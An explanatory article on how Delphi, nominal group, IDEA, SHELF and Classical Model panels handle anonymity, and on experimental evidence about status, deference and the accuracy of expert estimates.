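# Anonymity in Delphi Panels and Structured Expert Elicitation

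## How Delphi, nominal group and IDEA panels handle identity

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting specialists' judgments on questions that data cannot yet settle, such as how many long-term illnesses people over 85 will have in 2035, or how likely an event is to happen before a given date. The organizers recruit a panel, ask every panelist the same carefully worded questions, and gather and combine the answers using a protocol fixed in advance. Food-safety agencies, conservation biologists, engineers and health economists use such protocols. Delphi, one of the best-known, came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its repeated questionnaires in 1953.

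Delphi's designers distrusted meetings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, listed three faults. The group's opinion leans toward whoever talks the most, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. A good deal of the talk serves personal or group interests while sounding like work on the problem, which Dalkey called noise. Groups also press their members to agree, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in his experiments on conformity. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, added that junior experts may defer to a senior one and so hold back part of what they know.

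One remedy is to hide who gave which estimate. Common protocols differ in whom they hide this from and when, so "anonymous" describes several quite different arrangements.

### Delphi

A Delphi exercise begins with a questionnaire that each panelist answers alone. At this point, panelists know only their own answers, while the organizers know everyone's.

Next the organizers send the panelists a summary of the answers. In the RAND experiments this summary consisted of the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organizers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend it or reconsider it. Organizers can also pass these reasons on to the panel without names. A panelist who answered 40 might then learn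 that the median was 12, that the middle half of the answers lay between 8 and 20, and that someone thinks any figure above 25 ignores a recent change in the law. She would not know who gave that reason or how eminent they are.

Each panelist revises or keeps her answer, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the organizers planned. After the last round, they compute a median or mean, which nobody has to agree to. Dalkey matched each feature of the design to one of the three faults of meetings: anonymity to dominant individuals, controlled feedback to noise, and the statistical summary to pressure for agreement. The summary reduces that pressure because it counts every answer, even if panelists still disagree widely at the end.

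When the statistical summary is the panel's median, it is also at least as close to the true value as half the panelists are, however the answers are spread. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and those people make up about half the panel. If the true value lies below, the same reasoning applies to the upper half. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, but it holds without anyone having to identify the best expert.

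Health researchers mostly use Delphi to rate statements, for instance on whether a drug is appropriate for a class of patients. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe the usual form, which has two rounds and often a nine-point scale. The second questionnaire shows each panelist their own earlier rating beside the panel's median and a selection of written comments. To produce these individual forms, the organizers need a file that links panelists to their answers. They need much the same file to remind panelists who have not replied. Delphi researchers therefore sometimes speak of "quasi-anonymity", because the organizers can tell who gave which estimate or argument but the other panelists normally cannot.

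### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique puts people in one room and alternates periods of silence and discussion. Dunham's *Nominal Group Technique* (1998) gives a script for it, based on a 1975 handbook by Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson. Five to nine people sit around a table with a flip chart at one end. The leader opens by telling them that there are no status differences between them in this meeting, which is perhaps better understood as a request to set status aside.

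Participants then write down their ideas in silence for about five minutes. The leader asks them not to talk or look at each other's worksheets, so each person's ideas are private until the second step, the round robin. In that step the leader goes around the table, takes one idea at a time from each person and writes it on the chart in that person's own words. Everyone now knows who proposed each idea, or at least who proposed it first, since people need not repeat an idea already on the chart. In the third step the group discusses each item in turn. Anyone may explain an idea, and its originator doesn't have to. Dunham lists the separation of ideas from personalities as a benefit of the technique, but it depends on good manners, because the whole table heard where each idea came from.

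The fourth step is a private vote. Each person picks the five most important items, writes each on an index card, and scores them from 5 for the most important down to 1. The leader shuffles all the cards together, a group member reads them out, and the leader adds up the points. Unless someone's handwriting is recognizable, not even the leader can tell who voted for what, so here the technique conceals more than Delphi does. In the version that McMillan and colleagues describe, participants use a ranking sheet and are promised only that their individual scores are confidential.

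A private vote at the end of a nominal group meeting doesn't help if a panelist was afraid to voice an idea earlier. McMillan and colleagues note that people with less power may feel unable to contradict someone with more, and that organizers usually address this when choosing participants, for example by holding separate meetings for pharmacists and for the public. The nominal group technique was designed for ideas and priorities, but the same steps produce an estimate if panelists write down a number instead of ranking items. In a similar hybrid, the RAND appropriateness method, panelists fill in a Delphi questionnaire, meet face to face to discuss the first-round results, and then fill in a second questionnaire.

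### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) follows a similar order with more attention to the numbers. It began with Australian government requests for better biosecurity advice, and its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament started in 2011 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of the steps.

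Panelists attend an introductory meeting, usually by teleconference, so they tend to know who else is on the panel. The organizers ask them not to discuss the exercise with one another until the discussion phase, but they may consult anyone else.

In the *Investigate* step, each panelist researches the questions and sends in a private first estimate. For a probability, the panelist gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order so that the best guess does not anchor the other two. For a quantity, the panelist also states their confidence (normally between 50% and 100%) that the interval contains the truth. Since panelists choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales every interval to a common level, typically 80% or 90%. With best guess *B*, lower bound *L*, stated confidence *C* and common level *S*, the new lower bound is *B* −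 (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*. For example, if a panelist's best guess is 10, lower bound is 6 and confidence is 50%, the 80% lower bound is 10 − 4 × 1.6, or 3.6. Panelists can correct the rescaled interval in the second round if they think it misrepresents them.

In IDEA's Discuss step, the organizers circulate a graph for each question. It shows the group average and every panelist's best guess and interval, labelled with a codename that panelists can pick for themselves. This reveals much more than a median and two quartiles, because panelists can see that one person's estimate is far from the others, though not whose it is. They then discuss the results by email, on a web forum, by telephone or in a workshop. The facilitator picks out contrasting results and asks what could make the true value high or low, which panelists can answer without revealing their own estimates. In a live discussion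 such as a conference call, however, the others know who is making each argument, so a panelist who argues at length that the figure must be high gives them a fair idea of which estimate is hers.

Hemming and colleagues state that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test reasoning, not to reach consensus. In the Estimate step that follows, each panelist makes a second estimate, again in private. Someone who defended a high figure in front of colleagues can lower it without publicly backing down, and someone who seemed to agree with the others can keep their first estimate.

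In the *Aggregate* step, the analyst takes separate means of the second-round lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds, excluding panelists who dropped out after the first round. Hemming and colleagues recommend reporting the individual second-round estimates next to the average. The organizers know whose codename is whose, so under the guide they should encrypt the files, limit how long they keep them, and tell panelists in writing who will have access. They should also consider asking permission before publishing panelists' names and credentials.

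### SHELF and the Classical Model

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares IDEA with two other established protocols. All three start with private, independent estimates, partly to guard against deference, but differ in the steps that follow.

In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, four to eight experts write down their judgments alone, the facilitator reveals them all, and the experts discuss them, usually face to face. They then have to agree on a single probability distribution representing what a "rational impartial observer" would reasonably believe after seeing their estimates and hearing their discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. O'Hagan reports that in his experience experts have always managed to agree on this. Identity has no formal protection at this stage, so preventing deference depends on whoever chooses the panel and on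 the facilitator, who encourages quiet experts to speak and restrains talkative ones. O'Hagan advises against inviting an expert who will naturally defer to another invited expert, and suggests considering whether to ask a very senior person with immovable views to submit them in writing. Practice varies a little. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a SHELF study of long-term survival after a cell therapy for multiple myeloma, in which the experts saw one another's first estimates without names at the meeting where they went on to agree on a joint one.

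Cooke's Classical Model is at the other extreme and allows no discussion of the estimates. Experts answer alone and cannot revise. They never see each other's answers, so they cannot defer to a colleague. To test the experts, the organizers add "seed" questions whose true values they know or soon will. A study of antibiotic resistance that Soares and colleagues cite used ten of these, asking for the same kinds of resistance rates in past periods for which data existed. The organizers score each expert on how often the true values fall where the expert's stated probabilities imply they should, and on how informative the answers are, then give the better performers more weight in the average. To apply these weights, the organizers must be able to connect every answer to the expert who gave it.

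### Four meanings of "anonymous"

Anonymity can mean hiding an estimate from the other panelists, as in the original definition of Delphi. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) wrote that opinions are not attributed to specific individuals when communicated to the group. An estimate can also be hidden from the organizers, as happens with shuffled cards but hardly ever in a Delphi study with personal feedback. A publication can report estimates without naming who gave them. The organizers can also keep the panel's membership secret from the public or from the panelists themselves. In many Delphi studies, panelists never learn who else is taking part.

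A panel can have one of these kinds of anonymity without the others. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop for the UK Department of Health on how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, spent a day in a room together. Nothing was hidden from the facilitator, and once the discussion began the experts explained their estimates to each other. The SHELF record also lists the participants by name. But the published account of what they said and estimated identifies them only by letter, so the panel was anonymous only in publication.

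The same workshop shows how this kind of anonymity limits what a reader can judge. The group agreed on a 20% probability that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts, F, had privately put that probability below 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for keeping the lower figure, but concedes that the record omits them. From the record alone, a reader can't tell whether F had the best argument or the highest rank. The people in the room could form a view on that, and only they were exposed to any influence F had.

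The first meaning therefore matters most for deference. Publication under a name can also put pressure on a panelist, but that pressure comes from an outside audience, so hiding estimates from colleagues does not relieve it.

### Influence and accuracy

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for moving toward other people's answers. *Normative influence* is changing an answer to win approval or avoid disapproval, and *informational influence* is changing it because other people's answers count as evidence. Suppose an engineer privately puts the chance of a dam failure at 20%, then hears the head of her department say 5%, and changes her answer to 10%. The influence was normative if she wanted to avoid an awkward conversation, and informational if she moved because the head has inspected the dam and she has not. The two are hard to separate in data because she writes 10% in both cases.

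Informational influence is often sensible, but it can go too far, as when the engineer assumes an inspection that never took place. In a panel, *conformity* means moving toward a majority or a prominent person when the evidence they offer does not justify the move. Either kind of influence can produce it. Researchers can seldom tell from a shift alone whether it was justified, so they use a score to check whether the estimates ended up closer to the truth.

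For quantities the simplest score is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Where answers vary enormously this works badly, because a few wild ones swamp the rest. Dalkey asked students things like how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, and answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. He accordingly measured the error of a group as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its median divided by the true answer. On this scale an answer twice too large and an answer half the right size are equally wrong, at 0.69 each, and a perfect answer scores zero. (Scoring of this sort lies behind the much-cited result that a questionnaire group beat a group that met on 13 questions out of 20.)

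An example in the guide by Hemming and colleagues shows how much the choice of scale matters when measuring error. An IDEA panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the panelists gave a best guess of 0.50 or less. The exception, codenamed LouLou, guessed so much higher that the group mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three panelists, including LouLou, revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The absolute error therefore fell from 10.02 to 0.18. On a logarithmic scale it fell from about 4.3 to 0.8, which is still a large improvement, but this scale makes it easier to see that the final mean was more than twice the true value.

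The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A panelist who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Some publications add the squared differences for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles all of these figures.

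Under the Brier score, a panelist who defers to a colleague against her own belief should expect a worse score. If she believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score, given that belief, is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Her report does not affect the second term. The first is zero only when she reports what she believes, and it grows with the square of any concession she makes to please a colleague. The score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, and even then a single question is weak evidence of accuracy, because an event with an 80% chance fails to occur one time in five. Comparisons between panels therefore rest on averages over many questions with known answers.

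## Why hiding identities could make estimates better or worse

The usual argument for hiding estimates from colleagues depends on five claims:

1. Panelists can tell which of their colleagues have high status.
2. They defer to those colleagues.
3. Status does not track accuracy on the question at hand.
4. Anonymity hides status.
5. Anonymity does not cost the panel anything as valuable as the independence it protects.

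The argument for anonymity depends on all five assumptions. If high-status panelists know more than the others, for example, deferring to them may improve the estimate, and anonymity makes this harder.

### Recognizing status and deferring to it

People quickly work out each other's status. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as epidemiology, biosecurity and frog biology, ranging from near-novices to people with decades of experience. Participants briefly described their training and careers to one another, then privately rated themselves and each colleague from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on a set of test questions. Each person's average rating from colleagues was the measure of their status.

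This measure rose with years of experience in all six workshops, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. It correlated even more strongly with participants' self-ratings (0.68 to 0.94). In some workshops most participants did not know one another, and an introduction of about a minute was enough to produce this agreement.

It is harder to observe whether experts then defer, but peer review allows a clean test because researchers can change only the name on a paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance manuscript. As they explain in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, the manuscript's authors were the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known young researcher, Sabiou Inoua. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65%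 of those who saw only Inoua's. Reviewers don't normally meet the author face to face, so it seems unlikely that many were trying to please Smith. They probably took his name as evidence about the paper, which is informational influence.

Weaker signals of status have weaker effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts that varied in the status of the author's country and university. These differences had little effect on the ratings. A Nobel laureate on a panel may therefore sway colleagues far more than someone who merely works at a famous university. Neither experiment put participants in a room with the person they were judging, as laboratory experiments on conformity do, so both leave out most of the social pressure that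 worried Delphi's designers.

### Whether status tracks accuracy

After the ratings, the participants in Burgman's workshops answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. The organizers took the correct answers from sources such as regulatory databases and experimental results not yet published. As in IDEA, participants answered privately, saw the group's estimates and in most cases discussed them, then answered privately again. The table gives the correlation between a person's status and the size of their error, so a negative number means that higher-status people were more accurate.

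| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

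None of these correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot be used to identify the accurate people, although every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate. Hanea and colleagues cite the study, among others, when they write that research has found no correlation between the quality of people's judgments and their credentials or peer recommendations.

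It is safer to say that status was a poor guide to accuracy than that it was no guide at all. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and they average about −0.2. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship would usually go undetected in workshops of this size.

Burgman and colleagues also compared the best-regarded person in each workshop with the group average. The group average was about as accurate or better, except in the risk analysis workshop, where the best-regarded person was slightly more accurate. But they used the individual's estimates from before discussion and the group's from after it, and discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. Some of the group's advantage may therefore come from the discussion.

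DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran a larger test in economics. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, they asked 208 academics to forecast how much effort online workers would put into a task under 15 different incentives. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited third of the academics did best, though the disadvantage of being highly cited was no longer statistically significant after controlling for rank and field. Academics who had written a paper on the type of incentive they were forecasting were no more accurate. The academics expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than the rest, but those 15 did slightly worse.

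Performance on a single trial question was more informative. The academics forecast how hard people would work for a 4-cent bonus, already knowing how hard they worked for no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents. Those who were more accurate on this forecast also tended to be more accurate on the other 14.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results for credentials in the Great Barrier Reef exercise that included the starfish question. It compared the first-round answers of 76 participants with 13 outcomes that became known later. Title, age, years of experience and self-rated expertise did not clearly predict accuracy. Participants had also nominated people they considered experts or novices with some insight. The six nominated novices who took part may have been slightly less accurate than the 13 nominated experts,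 but six people are too few to be sure, and nobody had nominated the most accurate participants. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet men were somewhat less accurate than women and more overconfident. Men's 80% intervals contained the true value about 61% of the time, against 81% for women.

All these comparisons are among people whom an organizer had already judged worth asking. The gap in accuracy between them and the general public can be large. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, but educated members of the public scored far below both. So expertise matters, but organizers have usually used most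 of the information in credentials by the time they have chosen a panel. Expertise can still make a difference after that. On four questions about AI progress in the same tournament, specialists gave what actually happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

How well seniority predicts accuracy also depends on the type of question. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), try to explain why some studies find experts impressive and others find them little better than chance. Experts do well where the task is regular and they quickly learn whether they were right, as in chess and weather forecasting. They do much worse in fields like clinical psychology, or when projecting disease rates far into the future. A senior weather forecaster has had thousands of chances to correct her mistakes, but a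 senior expert on once-in-a-century events has had almost none, so her seniority is a much weaker sign of accuracy. Organizers tend to convene panels for questions on which experts have had little feedback, which strengthens the case for anonymity.

### What anonymity hides and what it costs

Panelists can still have unequal influence when their estimates are anonymous. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) compares open discussion to a network with a few people at its center, because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence whether or not they have high status. They can't gain it this way when panelists exchange only numbers, as in the early Delphi experiments. When panelists also exchange reasons, the persuasive ones regain some of that advantage, even under codenames. In a small field, panelists may also recognize a colleague from the data she cites.

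The main drawback of anonymity is that panelists can no longer tell who has relevant knowledge. In the earlier dam example, the engineer's head of department had inspected the dam and she had not. If she sees the head's estimate of 5% without a name or explanation, she has no reason to give it more weight than any other answer. Panelists can fix this without naming themselves by explaining their estimates in writing, for example by saying that they inspected the dam in March and found no cracks. The reef panels exchanged evidence in this way. One participant, identified only by a number, pointed out that divers had counted just 0.05 starfish per survey tow the year before. Another withdrew a best guess of 60 as a mistake.

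Some of what a panelist knows is hard to write down. An experienced inspector may have a good sense of which cracks matter without being able to explain it, and her colleagues might reasonably trust her because she has been right before. She can tell them about her record in her rationale, but doing so may reveal who she is.

### A panel of five

Much can depend on whether the high-status panelist is right. In a small example, five panelists estimate a quantity at 60, 80, 90, 110 and 200. The median is 90, and the panelist who answered 200 has by far the highest status.

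Suppose five panelists estimate 60, 80, 90, 110 and 200, so the median is 90. If everyone can see who gave which estimate, and the other four each move 40% of the way toward 200, their answers become 116, 128, 134 and 146, and the median rises to 134. If the organizers instead hide the names and report only the median, and all five panelists move 40% of the way toward it, the answers become 72, 84, 90, 102 and 156, and the median is still 90.

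| True value | Error with names visible | Error with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 10 |
| 190 | 56 | 100 |

Anonymity gives the better estimate if the true value is 100 and the worse one if it is 190. The two arrangements are equally accurate if the true value is 112, halfway between their medians. The organizers can't tell from the five numbers which side of 112 the truth is on, so they have to judge beforehand how far status is likely to reflect knowledge of this question.

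Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, work out a general version of this condition for panels that report the mean. They assume that each panelist's first estimate is independent and correct on average, but that some panelists are more precise than others. Panelist *i*'s estimate has variance *σᵢ*², which is the average squared distance from the truth. After everyone has influenced everyone else, the group's mean is a weighted average of the first estimates. Panelist *i*'s weight *xᵢ* measures how much influence she had, and the weights add up to 1. Influence improves the group's estimate when

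Σ *xᵢ*²*σᵢ*² < (1/*n*²) Σ *σᵢ*²

where *n* is the number of panelists. The right-hand side is the expected squared error if everyone has equal weight. The best possible weights are proportional to 1/*σᵢ*².

In the five-person panel, everyone starts with a weight of 20%. If four panelists move their estimates 40% of the way toward the fifth panelist's, her weight rises to 52% and each of theirs falls to 12%. If all five are equally precise, this raises the expected squared error by 64% and makes the panel about as accurate as an independent panel of three. Deference helps only if the fifth panelist's typical error (the square root of her variance) is less than two-thirds of her colleagues'.

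Even a panelist who knows more than the others can therefore have too much influence. If her typical error is 20% smaller than theirs, her ideal weight is about 28%. At 52%, the group does worse than if no one had deferred to her. The correlations that Burgman and colleagues found make it doubtful that high-status panelists often have an advantage large enough to justify that much deference.

### When one influential person helps

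Tian and colleagues assume that first estimates are right on average, but real ones often are not. When people guess quantities, most answers tend to be low and a few are very high. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) shows that in such cases a group's mean can improve when one person has extra influence, even if that person is chosen at random.

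Suppose the highest answer in the panel of five is 2,000 instead of 200, and the true value is 100. The mean is then 468. If the whole panel moves 40% of the way toward a randomly chosen member, four times out of five that member is one of the sensible ones, and the mean falls to between 305 and 325. One time out of five it is the person who said 2,000, and the mean rises to 1,081. Giving one person extra influence usually improves the estimate here, but sometimes makes it much worse.

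Almaatouq and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants to test whether the best way to spread influence in a group depends on the pattern of first estimates. For each task, they checked whether those estimates fitted a bell curve or a curve with a long tail of high values. When estimates were bell-shaped, groups made smaller errors if influence was spread evenly. Long-tailed estimates were more common, and with those, groups made smaller errors if influence was concentrated. This result is an objection to the view that equal influence is always better, and it applies to Delphi, which they count among the methods that spread influence fairly evenly.

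The objection is weaker against a Delphi panel that reports a median, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. In the example, the median is 90 whether the top answer is 200 or 2,000. IDEA panels, however, report means. One wild guess badly distorted the starfish panel's first mean, but discussion largely corrected it without giving anyone special authority.

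### Why equal movement is not enough

In the five-person example, the anonymous panel's median was no better after feedback than before. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the median, the order of their estimates doesn't change, and the median stays where it was. In a panel with an odd number of members, the median also stays the same if people move by different fractions, as long as everyone stops short of it.

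The median improves only if the middle panelist changes their estimate or another panelist moves to the other side of it. Seeing the median alone gives them no reason to do either, but a good argument might. Suppose three panelists estimate 60, 90 and 110, and the true value is 100. If the panelist who said 60 reads an anonymous rationale from the one who said 110 and changes her answer to 105, the median rises from 90 to 105 and its error halves.

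Even when panelists see only the group's average, the mean of their revised answers depends on who moves. The original five answers have a mean of 108. If everyone moves 40% of the way toward 108, the mean does not change. Suppose again that the truth is 100. If only the two panelists who are furthest off (those who said 60 and 200) move by the same percentage, the mean falls to about 104.5. If those two keep their answers and the other three move, it rises to about 111.5. Tian and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups in which everyone is equally well connected. In these groups, influence improves the mean when the more accurate members are less easily swayed and makes it worse when they are more easily swayed.

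Feedback improves an anonymous panel's estimates only if the less accurate members revise their answers more than the others do. They can't be certain that they are less accurate, so they would have to be less sure of their answers, or more open to a good argument, than colleagues who are nearly right. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* describes at least one experiment in which the less accurate clinicians did revise their answers more.

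## Experiments comparing anonymous panels with groups that meet

A committee might improve more by talking than an anonymous panel does by revising, even if the panel's less accurate members do most of the revising. Researchers have compared the two by putting questions with known answers to both kinds of group. Most have tested students on almanac facts, where answers can be scored the same day.

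The results are harder to interpret than they look because a Delphi panel differs from a committee in more than anonymity. Its members also write instead of talking, revise their answers at least once and don't have to agree, and an analyst computes the group's answer. Any of these differences could explain why one format does better than the other.

### The RAND experiments

Dalkey compared anonymous panels with face-to-face groups in two of his 1968 experiments. In the first, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer split into two groups of five. They had 20 almanac questions in four blocks of five. When one group discussed a block face to face, the other answered it by questionnaire, so every question received one answer from a meeting and one from an anonymous panel.

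The meetings followed an unusually orderly procedure. The group chose a leader at random, listed everything its members knew that was relevant to the question, worked out several ways to use that information to reach an answer, made an estimate by each, and judged which was the most solid. It then tried to agree on an answer, and did so on 19 of the 20 questions. In the questionnaire sessions, the students sat in separate cubicles and went through four rounds. After the first round, they saw the median and quartiles of the previous one. In some rounds they also rated their own competence and gave reasons. In both formats, a block took about two and a half hours, or half an hour per question.

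The anonymous median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the meeting's consensus was closer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four. An analysis of variance found no significant difference, but a rank-based test favored the questionnaires. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, called the result marginal support for Delphi at best.

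Even if one format had clearly been more accurate, the result would have been weak evidence about anonymity, because the formats also differed in other ways. The anonymous panels wrote their answers over four rounds, and the median was used as their estimate. The groups that met talked once and negotiated a number. Perhaps their members had good private estimates but then agreed on a worse figure. The extra rounds may even have hurt the anonymous panels, whose answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

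In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles of the whole group's answers, and answered again. They then split into seven groups of three and one pair, discussed the questions, and each wrote a third answer individually. Dalkey warned them beforehand about the usual faults of discussion and asked them to guard against them. The table shows how the median of all 23 answers changed.

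| Step | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Median less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous feedback (first to second answer) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Small-group discussion (second to third answer) | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Both together (first to third answer) | 11 | 0 | 9 |

This comparison is better because nobody had to agree and the group's answer was always the median of 23 individual answers. But discussion always came after feedback, which might already have corrected the easiest mistakes. The feedback also summarized 23 people's answers, while each discussion drew on the knowledge of two or three. The numbers are also small. Of the 12 medians that feedback changed, 8 improved, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would happen by chance about 39% of the time. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that discussion helps after a round of feedback, but almost no reason to think that anonymity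 made the feedback useful.

Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell with a far more lopsided result. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some groups used a four-round Delphi. The others could communicate freely and choose their own method, so it is unclear what they did. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and the other groups' forecasts for 2. The study compares a structured procedure with an improvised one, and anonymity was only one part of the structure.

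Afterward, Campbell brought the groups together to agree on answers for four or five of the same indices. Discussion made the two Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine, and improved the answers of the two groups that had worked informally in six out of nine. The Delphi forecasts were better to begin with, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. This may explain the difference even if meetings don't undo the benefit of Delphi. Dalkey saw the same pattern in his own anonymous panels, where revising the first median tended to make it less accurate if it was already very close to the truth.

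He wrote that the three studies did not give a clear and simple outcome, but that discussion had shown no advantage over taking a median and more often than not seemed to make estimates worse.

### How answers moved between rounds

Most of the RAND data came from anonymous panels alone, so they can be used to measure the effect of feedback but not to test whether a meeting would do better. Across 11 groups and 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth between the first and second rounds on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and did not change on 80. In every group, the median moved closer on at least as many questions as it moved further away.

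To find out why, Dalkey divided the panelists on each question into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be closer to both the group's median and the truth. This pattern is enough to improve a group's average even if nobody learns anything about the question, because the less accurate panelists move toward the rest. Tian and colleagues later worked out this condition mathematically.

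After the second round, the full group beat the holdouts more often than this mechanism could explain, in 125 cases compared with 94 before. Dalkey therefore looked at how far people moved their answers, and described two forces. The "pull of the median" was strong. People whose answers lay further from the median were more likely to change them, and made bigger changes. The "pull of the true" was much weaker but still visible. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, although no one had told them the true answer. Dalkey suspected that the panel had knowledge it had not used in the first round, and that the feedback brought it out.

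After panelists saw the group's median, their answers converged much more than they improved. In the first round, groups whose members agreed closely tended to make small errors. Second-round groups with the same degree of agreement made larger errors on average, because some of that agreement came from panelists moving toward the median. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, and considered telling each panelist only where their answer ranked in the group, so that they would have no exact figure to aim for.

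Hiding names did not prevent this, since the panelists were responding to the median itself. Written reasons did not help in these experiments either. In one test, panelists whose second-round answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers explained why, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. This group became no more accurate than a control group that saw only medians and quartiles. The choice of questions may partly explain the result, since students guessing the number of telephones in Africa seldom have reasons that would inform the others.

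### When Delphi came last

A 1973 experiment by Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster found the opposite. They asked people to judge from someone's height or weight how much more likely that person was to be a man than a woman. The correct answers can be calculated from population statistics. In a later version of the task, for example, 64 out of 100 people who are 5 feet 8 inches tall are men, so the odds are about 1.8 to 1.

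Seaver describes the four formats they compared:

- Some participants worked alone, and the researchers averaged their answers.
- Delphi groups made estimates, received feedback without discussion and made estimates again.
- Nominal groups made private estimates, talked, and made private estimates again.
- Interacting groups talked first and then made private estimates.

In every format the researchers combined the final individual answers with a geometric mean, and no group had to reach a consensus. This removed two of the differences that had confounded the first RAND experiment. The only difference between the interacting and nominal groups was that the interacting groups skipped the first private estimate. Members of nominal groups, unlike Delphi panelists, talked to each other and knew who had said what.

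*A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978) found that nominal groups came closest to the true ratios and Delphi groups did worst. The estimates people made after seeing their colleagues' answers were no better than their first ones, and sometimes worse. On this task, talking helped but anonymous feedback did not. The Delphi groups were anonymous and also had no discussion, so the experiment can't show which of the two hurt their estimates.

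The result may also depend on how errors are scored. Fischer, whose own experiment found no such gap, pointed out that a large error in a ratio can be a tiny error in a probability. If the true odds are 100 to 1 and a group says 50 to 1, the ratio is off by 50, but the probability is 98% instead of 99%. If the true odds are 1 to 1 and a group says 2 to 1, the ratio is off by only 1, but the probability is 67% instead of 50%. Under the Brier score, the second error is about 300 times as large as the first. A few extreme questions could therefore determine which format looks best when researchers average errors in ratios.

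*When oracles fail* (Fischer, 1981) compared four ways of combining probability forecasts: a plain average, discussion until the group agreed, Delphi, and an estimate-talk-estimate procedure like that of the nominal groups. According to Seaver's summary of an earlier report on the experiment, participants learned a college freshman's sex, high school grades and test scores, then gave the probability that the student's grade average would fall into each of four ranges. Fischer scored the forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards people for reporting what they believe.

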